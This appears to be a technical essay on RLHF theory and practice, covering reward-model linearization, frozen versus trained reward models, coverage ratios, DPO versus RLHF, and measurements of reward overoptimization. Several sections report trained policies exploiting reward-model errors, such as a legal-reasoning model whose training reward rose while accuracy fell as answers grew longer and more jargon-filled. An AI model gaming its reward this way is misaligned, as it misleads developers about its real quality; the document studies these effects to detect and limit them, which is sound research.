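The gradient ∇f lists how much the reward would change with each weight. It replaces φ, and the initial network determines it before training. Gopalan and colleagues use the same approximation for DPO. The dimension is still the number of trainable weights, so a useful bound would have to count only the directions in which the gradients vary appreciably. The inner product of two answers' gradients is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one answer changes the score of the other.

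In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the fixed-feature approximation on RoBERTa-base, an early language model, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They counted the approximation as holding only if the linearized model recovered at least half of fine-tuning's improvement and the kernel stayed similar throughout training. A classifier built on the initial kernel consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of those also met the other conditions. On movie-review sentiment with 16 examples per label, the kernel classifier scored 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0%. The approximation failed on opinion polarity, question types and three tasks about whether one text supports another. For question types, the kernel classifier scored 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%.

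Malladi and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand, and their kernel threshold is loose. It allows an average relative change of up to 2, so a kernel whose entries had all doubled would pass. They attribute the failures to poorly suited prompts, such as a lone colon for classifying questions by type. The approximation works best when the task resembles the word prediction that the model already does. Reward models usually lack this advantage because developers replace the output layer that predicts words. When Malladi and colleagues added a new output layer, the kernel classifier scored up to 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt had been only 3 points.

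Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning by gradient descent is nearly linear, LoRA with a large enough rank is also nearly linear and has almost the same kernel. The proof does not cover cases where full fine-tuning is not nearly linear, and LoRA does not make training linear by itself.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, make the linear approximation more accurate by adding a penalty, (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving away from the initial weights. The penalty keeps the distance the weights travel below a fixed limit; without it, their bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time. But their bound on the gap between the network and its linear version still grows with training time, and too large a λ can hurt performance. Their theory also assumes squared error, whereas reward models are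 trained with the logistic loss on comparisons.

A team can check the approximation on its own reward model by computing the right-hand side of the formula with the final weights and comparing the predicted reward gaps with the actual ones on held-out pairs. Measuring how far the activations moved is easier but less conclusive. If training only rotated the activations, they could move a long way without changing which rewards a linear layer can express.

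### Frozen and trained reward models

Some developers do freeze the network. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes this as common when computing power or data are scarce, and includes an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B that trains only a layer whose inputs are 2,048 fixed features. The assumption holds exactly in this setup, but it is uncertain how much accuracy the team loses by freezing the network.

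In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared the options on Gemma 2B. They trained the models on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested them on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two other datasets. The "trained" models use LoRA. The "regularized" models, which they propose, are also trained to preserve the network's ability to generate text.

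| Training comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment (new) | MT-Bench (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | Regularized | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Regularized | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
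| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Regularized | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 comparisons, the frozen model did better than the trained one on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With more data, it did worse on every test. Fifty times as many comparisons raised its accuracy on familiar data by only 1.6 points, compared with 6.0 for the trained model. The frozen model would be expected to level off like this if its features cannot express the reward, and it did so even with a nonlinear output layer, which can express more than the theorem's linear one. Part of the gap may come from poor fitting, however, because Yang and colleagues report the same low learning rate and two passes over the data for all their LoRA-scale experiments, and a new output layer trained alone may need a higher rate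 or more passes.

Their results also show the problem with the confidence set. Averaging three reward models, trained from different random starts on 400,000 comparisons, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on familiar data and by 3.4 points on HHH-Alignment. Averaging can help only if the models make different errors, so training runs that look similar on familiar data can disagree considerably on other data.

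Freezing only part of a network has mixed effects. In *GRAM* (2025), it raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score by 2.6 points but brought no similar gain for a 3-billion-parameter model, and it could lower accuracy on familiar data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong reward models from a linear layer on frozen features of models that process images and text, but the signals the linear layer picks up depend on which layer the features come from. A poor result with last-layer features therefore does not rule out better features in earlier layers.

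### Whether training damages useful features

Yang and colleagues explain the reversal at 8,000 comparisons with a finding by Kumar and colleagues in computer vision. A new output layer starts with random weights, and the training signal passes through it to reach the layers beneath. Early updates therefore push activations in partly random directions, which can damage features that would have been useful on other data.

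Their remedy keeps the original output layer alongside the new one. Training gives 99% of the loss weight to predicting the preferred answer and 1% to a second task, which in the best version is raising the probability of the preferred text. With 400,000 comparisons, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on familiar data and by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. The gain was larger when data were scarce. On RewardBench, a Mistral 7B reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons improved from 68.2% to 78.3%. Its reward layer was linear, so a more flexible output layer does not explain that gain.

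We would expect larger gains on new data if ordinary training damages useful features. But the second task can also prevent overfitting, as Yang and colleagues note, and averaging three ordinary models produced roughly half the improvement on HHH-Alignment without protecting any features.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) test the explanation more directly in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the squared distance between the reward model's activations on the answer and those of a frozen copy of the original network. A small model learns from human or other reference labels, then labels new pairs for an 8-billion-parameter model to learn from. Le and colleagues train on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and test on others of the same kind. In one case, ANCHOR increased the large model's lead over its small teacher on unfamiliar data from 0.6 to 4.4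 points.

ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods. The comparisons overlap, since 24 measure the gain on new data and another 24 measure the same gain minus any loss on familiar data. Among the failures, a Qwen model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset remained 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Because the labels came from a weaker model, the penalty may help partly by stopping the larger model from copying its teacher's mistakes. All the models used rank-16 adapters, so limiting training to a small adapter did not prevent poor transfer.

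### Theories with fewer restrictions

Sun and colleagues prove a convergence rate for deep reward networks. The reward can be any sufficiently smooth function of d numbers that describe the answer, not just a linear one, but the map that produces those numbers must still be known in advance. Their theory therefore covers a deep network on top of frozen features. It also assumes that training comes close to the best fit the network can achieve.

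Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in predicted choice rates shrinks as

n^(−s/(s + d)),

where s combines the smoothness and regularity of the reward. If s is 4 and d is 10, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons. If d is 4,096, it takes about 10^308 times as many. This is a worst case over all smooth rewards, and real rewards may be much simpler, but the theorem gives no practical assurance at the width of a language model.

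*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, using algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes when one training example is replaced. The theory assumes that the true rewards are known rather than learned from comparisons, so n counts prompts. The trained policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend explicitly on d.

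This result keeps the fixed feature map and linear reward but replaces the usual requirement of full coverage with a weaker one. Any answer's features must lie almost entirely within the directions along which the policy's answers to the training prompts vary, and the remainder must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The constant in the bound grows when some of those directions show little variation, so a high dimension can still loosen the bound indirectly. Li and colleagues also assume that the features of all possible answers to a prompt are linearly independent. With 4,096 features, that allows at most 4,096 answers per prompt, fewer than the number of possible two-word replies.

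Li and colleagues' analysis covers gradient-based training, but matching the 1/√n rate with n prompts takes n² steps of full gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ steps for the full version and 10¹⁶ for the stochastic one. The experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions. Li and colleagues warn that the linear reward may miss risks from more complex human preferences.

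None of these theories fits a reward model that writes a judgment before scoring, such as the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. Its final activations depend on the reasoning it wrote, so the same answer can have different features on different runs. Even if every weight is frozen, the model has no single φ(x, y) from which to compute Σ.

### Comparing a frozen model with the full one

For reward models that do give each answer a score, a team can measure how much worse the model performs when its features are fixed. The team computes the initial network's activations once for every answer, fits a linear layer on them to the comparisons, and trains the full reward model on the same comparisons. The linear fit should run until the loss stops falling, with its own learning rate and a penalty on large weights chosen on validation data. Trying activations from several layers guards against a poor choice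 of features.

The team then tests both models on held-out pairs and on shifted pairs, which differ from the training data in their prompts, their writing style or the model that wrote the answers. If the two models disagree on 20% of 2,000 shifted pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

If the linear model does as well as the full one, the team can use the linear model and compute d, Σ and the coverage term as the theorem defines them. If the full model is clearly better on both familiar and shifted pairs, the theorem's bound applies to a worse model than the one the team will use. If the full model is better on familiar pairs but worse on shifted ones, it has probably learned features specific to its training data, and the team can try more varied comparisons or one of the regularization methods.

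Accuracy on pairs may not be enough to decide which reward model to use. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily choose better among several sampled answers. It also reports that retraining on verified outputs of the policy improved these choices but lowered benchmark accuracy. The team should therefore also have each reward model pick the best of several answers from its own policy, and ask people which picks they prefer.

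## Checking whether the data cover what the trained model will say

Training moves the policy away from the answers that people compared and towards others that the reward model scores highly. Theorists usually express how well the data cover these new answers as a ratio of probabilities,

π(y given x) / μ(y given x),

where μ is the distribution from which developers drew the compared answers. A ratio of 100 means that the trained policy gives the answer 100 times as often as the data collection produced it.

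The largest ratio, C, limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. Suppose the average squared error on answers drawn from μ is 0.25, or a typical error of 0.5 reward units. Under the trained policy, each answer counts at most C times as much, so the typical error is at most 0.5 · √C, which is 1 unit if C is 4 and 50 units if C is 10,000.

### Three kinds of coverage

Global coverage, the strongest condition, requires the ratio to be at most C for every possible policy and every answer. For each answer, there is a possible policy that always gives it, so μ must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. C therefore can't be smaller than the number of possible answers, which is about 10^2349 for answers of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Theorists can instead require coverage for a smaller class of policies, but the class has to include every policy that training might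 reach.

KL-ball coverage requires a limit on the ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below some value. Single-policy coverage requires it only for one target, usually the optimal policy, and is the weakest of the three conditions if the target lies inside the ball. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), methods without built-in protection against overestimating rewards typically need coverage of all policies. The pessimistic method in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's theorem has this protection, so it needs coverage only of the policy it is compared with.

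Some definitions, such as Raheja and Pochhi's, replace the largest ratio with the average ratio over the policy's own answers. This version is easier to satisfy because the average is never larger than the maximum.

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes explicit that the target policy in single-policy coverage depends on β, the weight on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy makes no answer more than e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. For R = 10, this limit is about 22,000 when β = 1 and about 3 × 10^43 when β = 0.1. A larger β keeps the target closer to the reference policy, which makes it easier to cover but possibly worse.

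Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that, with a KL penalty, a policy whose value is close to the optimum also covers the optimal policy well. They measure coverage by the average ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the other policy's. With a reward bound of R = 1 and a policy 0.1 short of the best value, their formula limits this ratio to 1.9 when the KL weight β is 1, and to about 5 × 10^8 when β is 0.1. The result supports collecting comparisons from good policies, but the guarantee is useful only when the KL penalty is strong.

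A team usually can't compute any of these quantities. The optimal policy depends on the true reward, which nobody knows. The compared answers often come from several models, as in Olmo 3, and developers rarely keep the probabilities those models assigned to the answers. A team can recompute the probabilities for open models if it knows which model wrote each answer and with what sampling settings, but it can't do this for answers written by people. For KL-ball coverage, it would also have to find the largest ratio across all policies in the ball.

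### How large the ratios become

Small changes to each token's probability multiply over the length of an answer. If the trained policy makes each of an answer's 500 tokens 10% more likely, the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that answer is 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10^20. Someone reading both models' answers might not notice a 10% change per token.

Choosing the best of n samples has a much smaller effect. An answer can win only if it appears among the n samples, which happens with at most n times its original probability. The ratio to the reference policy therefore never exceeds n. The KL divergence is at most

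log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64. These limits describe coverage only if the compared answers also came from the reference policy.

By the calculation above, even a ratio of n can increase the typical error by a factor of √n, or 8 for n = 64. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that some problems come close to this worst case, where the loss grows in proportion to √n times the reward model's error.

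For policies trained by other methods, the KL divergence gives a lower limit on the average ratio but no upper limit. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the policy's answers, so the average ratio is at least e^KL, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats. But a KL divergence of 1 nat doesn't guarantee small ratios, because a policy can stay within that limit and still give, 1% of the time, an answer that the reference policy gives with a probability of about 10^(−46). *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes more generally that a KL limit determines which policies need coverage but doesn't limit their ratios.

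Coverage also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also defines coverage for policies with a limited forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's. Suppose half of a trained policy's answers are a single text that the reference policy produces with probability 10^(−30), and the other half follow the reference policy. The forward divergence is only 0.7 nats, while the usual one is about 34. Forward divergence is easy to measure on existing answers, but it can stay small even when the trained policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never produces.

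### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use these definitions to distinguish offline from online training. Offline methods such as DPO learn only from a fixed set of comparisons. Online methods such as PPO also sample answers from the current policy during training, but need no new human labels. The paper assumes that the compared answers come from the reference policy and that the learned reward, explicit or implicit, is accurate on average for those answers.

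The proof for DPO uses three answers and a reference policy that gives only the first two. Suppose both have a true reward of 0, so the optimal policy equals the reference policy, and suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both. With β = 0.1, the DPO policy gives each of them e^(−1) times, or 37%, as often as the optimal policy does. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the other 63% goes to the third answer, about which the data contain no information.

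The error doesn't show up in training. Both implicit rewards are wrong by the same amount, so the policy predicts every comparison correctly, and more comparisons of the first two answers would change nothing. Since the reference policy never gives the third answer, the KL divergence is infinite and so is the loss under the RLHF objective. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the divergence is finite in practice. If the reference policy gave the third answer with probability 10^(−20), the divergence would be about 28 nats and the KL penalty would be 2.8 reward units, in addition to any harm the answer itself causes.

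RLHF avoids this outcome because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own answers. If the policy starts to give the third answer, the penalty rises. This argument requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, which developers often ensure by clipping or normalizing them. If all scores lie between −R′ and R′, the best policy can score at most 2R′ higher than the reference policy, so its KL divergence can't exceed 2R′/β.

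Song and colleagues then prove a bound for each method. The loss of DPO is at most a constant times C · √ε, where ε is the average squared reward error and C is the global coverage constant. The RLHF bound has the same form, but C only has to cover policies within 2R′/β nats of the reference policy, so the bound is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller.

The coverage constant can still be far too large to use. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, the KL ball has a radius of 100 nats, and policies inside it can have extremely large probability ratios to the reference policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can grow exponentially with the divergence. They conjecture that ordinary RLHF would fail if the data covered only the optimal policy, because the KL penalty doesn't penalize uncertain answers enough. Explicit pessimism would be sufficient, but the known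 method requires too much computation for language models.

Other theorists have improved the error rates under single-policy coverage. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that earlier work first showed the loss shrinking as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and later as 1/n. At the newer rate, four times as many comparisons would quarter the loss instead of halving it. Both rates assume this coverage, so a team cannot use them to check whether its own data cover the optimal policy.

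### HyPO

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on existing comparisons, then samples new answers from the current policy and uses them to estimate and reduce the KL divergence. It doesn't require labels for the new answers or a separate reward model.

HyPO was tested on summarizing Reddit posts. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, and GPT-4 judged them. The table gives averages over three runs.

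| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

HyPO won more often and moved less far from the reference policy. The win-rate gain is clear for the larger model but only about twice its standard error for the smaller one. The KL values also show that these policies fall far short of the theory's requirement. A divergence of 44.9 nats implies an average ratio of at least 3 × 10^19, and 27.1 nats implies at least 6 × 10^11. The bound therefore can't explain why the smaller HyPO model works as well as it does.

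For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations, its score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO and to 8.09 with HyPO. On summaries, HyPO's win rate was still lower than published results for PPO. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better, which their theory does not account for.

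### Learning about answers outside the data

Policies with such large ratios can work because a reward model may generalize. If answers share features, comparing two of them can provide information about a third. The ratio doesn't reflect this because it treats every answer as separate.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that have the features [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1]. People compare only the first two. The second answer differs from the first in the same way as the third differs from the second, so a linear reward learned from the first two also determines the reward of the third. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and training correctly moves the policy to the third answer while making both compared answers less likely. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the third answer the worst.) This explains why DPO sometimes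 lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers without making the policy worse.

The effect also appeared in a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features, where the comparisons covered only the first 50 answers. Both DPO and online training raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among those 50. In a second simulation, each of 500 answers had a separate reward and the data covered half of them. DPO then moved probability to answers outside the data, even though the data gave no information about whether those answers were good.

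The coverage term in the linear theorem accounts for shared features, so it can be small even when the ratios are huge. A team that relies on this kind of generalization also has to check the theorem's assumptions about the features and the reward.

### Answers that people rarely compared

Poor coverage can also mean that people compared an answer only once or twice, as in the four-answer example that motivates pessimism. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a simpler example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The third answer again has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. Nothing limits the estimated rewards here, so if the third answer wins, maximum likelihood gives it an infinitely higher reward than the first. The policy then always chooses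 it and earns 0 instead of 1.

The same mechanism may also help explain why reward models such as InstructGPT's overfit. In the example, the model fits the frequent pair early, then widens the reward gap for the rare pair in later passes. A single step of gradient descent from equal rewards instead moves each answer's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. The first answer has about 460 more wins than losses, while the third has at most one, so the first still ranks highest however the single comparison is labeled. Stopping early thus gives some protection against rare comparisons, but training may end before the rewards of the frequent pairs reach their correct values.

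Iterative data smoothing keeps training but, after each pass, replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In the language-model experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. For a rare pair, the model might predict 52% after the first pass, which changes a label of 1 to 0.66. If it predicts 53% after the second, the label becomes 0.57. So the label approaches one half before the reward has moved far.

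For a frequent pair, the model soon predicts the correct 73%. A label of 1 then becomes 0.81 and a label of 0 becomes 0.51, but the average over all the pair's labels remains 0.73, so the model keeps what it has learned. The method needs the rewards to change faster than the labels for frequent pairs and more slowly for rare ones. The third answer's reward stays close to its starting value, between the rewards of the other two answers. A pessimistic method would instead lower this reward because it is uncertain.

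Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated problems with 10 and 20 answers and 60 comparisons. The smoothed rewards led to the best answer, while maximum likelihood and a pessimistic version of it both overoptimized. Zhu and colleagues think pessimism failed because rewards had no limit in this test. The test used a single random seed, and its outcome depends heavily on which comparisons occur, so it shows the mechanism but not how often smoothing helps.

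They then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss of the smoothed ones kept falling. When they used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy, the true reward fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. The policy was very small even for 2024. Zhu and colleagues also accept that bias in the labels may contribute to overoptimization, and smoothing would not correct a bias that appears in many comparisons.

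### The first measurements of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the effect systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, then optimized policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold score as optimization progressed.

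The gold score first rose and then fell. Two simple curves describe it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best of n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The improvement falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak on the first curve, and at 7.4 times on the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The other curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

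Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the constant a hardly changed with the reward model's size, while b shrank smoothly, so larger models mainly reduced the damage from further training. More comparisons also helped, although their effect on the constants was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times did not raise it.

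The results also limit what a team can infer from a KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so 10 nats may be too much for one method and harmless for another. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at nearly the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. A KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but not the gold score, and had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

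Random error alone would not produce the decline. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, selecting for a higher score still raises the true reward, but only half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data, where the learned relation between score and quality no longer holds. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This explanation fits the coverage theory, but the experiment did not vary coverage separately.

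### What later experiments have changed

By 2024 researchers had found the same rise and fall in quality without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, measuring quality by GPT-4 win rates. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

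*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softened best-of-n, which picks one of the n samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked. Always taking the highest-scoring sample is preferable when the reward model is accurate, but some intermediate strength of selection is best when it has errors. A team that cannot improve its reward model can therefore reduce the damage from those errors by optimizing less.

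The largest recent measurement concerns the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to fit cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat answers as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that no method can improve the average reward by more than

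σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are suitable for a given prompt. A method that they construct comes within a constant factor of this limit. Beyond a budget of about log(pM) nats, further optimization can't be supported by the data. The logarithm makes additional data surprisingly weak. If p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 24%.

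They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so these data can't distinguish it from the √(log M) curve. When noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's choice, the fit fell to around 95% or 96%.

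A team can't yet set its KL budget from this result, because p has no direct counterpart in a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8.0 if p = 0.01. The experiment also tested only well-covered answers. Aouad and colleagues either picked the best of the sampled answers or reweighted them, so no answer's ratio could exceed 8,192. They leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

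Another recent experiment, reported in *Better Call Reward* (2026), did train a policy, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO on a legal-reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward used in training rose while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger set of 320 examples, the model got 141 wrong that it used to get right and had corrected 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

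The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 during the early decline of 17 percentage points, which does not by itself show that the measure failed. A divergence of 0.00725 nats for whole answers can change the probability of any outcome by at most 6 points, and the two checkpoints can differ from each other by at most about 8. Noise in 84 examples could explain part of the gap between 8 and 17. The logged value may also be an average per token, in which case a 300-token answer would have a divergence of about 2 nats. A team that reads such a log as a value for whole answers will badly underestimate how far its policy has moved.

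### Measurements on the trained policy

A team can measure the KL divergence of the trained policy π from π₀ without any labels. The team samples answers from π, sums log π − log π₀ over each answer's tokens, and averages the totals. If the totals have a standard deviation of 15 nats, 400 answers give a standard error of 0.75 nats. The answers must come from π because those in the preference data leave out anything new in the trained policy's answers.

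The practical manual *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a KL divergence of 3 to 10 nats during training healthy, but gives no evidence for the range. Methods differ so much in how they use KL divergence that the value at which quality peaked in the team's own earlier runs with the same method is a more reliable reference point. If the compared answers came from other models, the team should also check whether they differ from the trained policy's answers in simple properties such as length. If 99% of the compared answers have fewer than 600 words but 20% of the trained policy's answers have more, the reward model is scoring lengths that the data barely contain, whatever the KL divergence.

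Disagreement among reward models can reveal less obvious gaps in coverage. The team trains, say, five reward models from different random starts and has each score two answers by the trained policy to the same prompt. It should then compare the models' predicted differences between the two answers, not the scores themselves. If the standard deviation of the five differences is typically 0.3 on held-out pairs from the original data but 1.2 on the trained policy's pairs, the data leave the reward models uncertain about the policy's answers. Low disagreement is weaker evidence of good coverage, because models trained on the same labels can all learn the same error, such as overrating long answers. Shared errors also limit ensembles as a remedy.

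Only fresh human labels show whether people prefer the new answers. For each of 500 prompts, the team can show people one answer from the trained policy and one from the reference policy, then compare the observed win rate with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model predicts 80% and people choose the new answers 55% of the time, the 25-point gap is far larger than the sampling error of about 4 points. A gold reward model can't fully replace this test. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with human preferences on 75.2% of validation pairs.

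Accuracy on individual labels is a less useful measure here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls for more than 80% agreement with people on new data, but even a perfect reward model may not reach that level because of label noise. Accuracy also falls when the two answers being compared are closer in quality.

The team can repeat the test at several checkpoints to find where training should have stopped. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints, it needs about 1,500 labels per checkpoint, or 3,000 in total. If people instead compare answers from the two checkpoints side by side, about 800 labels are enough. The team can also use these labels to train the next reward model, but should keep some out of training to test that model.

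## Checking whether training reaches the policy the theorem describes

Most theorems about RLHF describe the policy that exactly maximizes an objective. For the KL-penalized objective, that policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). For the pessimistic method of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, it is the policy with the best worst-case reward. Training a language model finds neither policy exactly, so a bound for the maximizer applies to the trained model only if there is also a bound on the optimization error.

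Latham and Moharrami explicitly assume that training reaches the policy their theorem describes. Their algorithm calls a "Policy Improvement Oracle", which returns the reweighted policy for any reward, and they warn that approximate optimization needs separate error control. In their experiment, each prompt has two candidate answers, so the normalizing sum Z(x) has only two terms, rather than a term for every possible text.

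### Exact and approximate optimizers

Developers approximate the exact policy with best-of-n sampling, DPO, or policy-gradient methods such as PPO. A policy-gradient method makes sampled answers more likely if they score above average, and PPO also clips its updates so that one batch can't change the policy much. Developers usually stop training after a few passes over the data, whether or not the policy has stopped changing.

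These methods can produce very different policies even on a small problem. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their estimated rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β = 0.5. Exact reweighting multiplies the probabilities by 1, 7.4 and 403, then divides the results by their sum, 5.6. The third answer's probability rises from 1% to 72%. If that answer's true reward is −1 and the other two estimates are correct, the average true reward falls from 0.08 to −0.60.

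| Policy | Probability of answers 1, 2, 3 | Average reward if the third is worth 3 | Average reward if it is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Exact reweighting | 16%, 12%, 72% | 2.28 | −0.60 |
| Reweighting without the third answer | 58%, 42%, 0% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient ascent, stopped early | 57%, 38%, 5% | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Best of 100 | 0%, 37%, 63% | 2.27 | −0.27 |
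| Exact maximizer with no KL penalty | 0%, 0%, 100% | 3.00 | −1.00 |

A learner that draws 100 samples from the reference policy has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing the third answer. If it then reweights only the first two answers, its expected reward is 0.42, whatever the third answer's true reward. Exact optimization gets 1.86 more than this if the reward model is right and 1.03 less if it is wrong. Ignoring the KL penalty, exact optimization therefore does better on average only if the reward model's estimate of 3 for the third answer has more than a 36% chance of being right.

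The gradient learner in the table gives each answer its own logit, the number that sets its probability, and follows the exact gradient. The gradient on a logit equals the answer's probability times the amount by which its estimated reward exceeds the average, which is 0.12 at the start. The initial gradient is 0.079 for the second answer and 0.029 for the third. The second answer's probability therefore rises faster at first, despite its lower estimated reward, because it is nine times as common. If the third answer's true reward is −1, the average true reward rises to about 0.33, then falls towards −0.60 as the third answer takes over, which matches the rise and fall in the overoptimization curves.

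Inexact optimization can thus lose reward, but it can also protect against an error in the reward. This protection is accidental. A pessimistic learner lowers its reward estimate for an answer when few comparisons bear on it, whereas a sampling learner misses answers that the reference policy rarely gives, excellent ones as often as bad ones.

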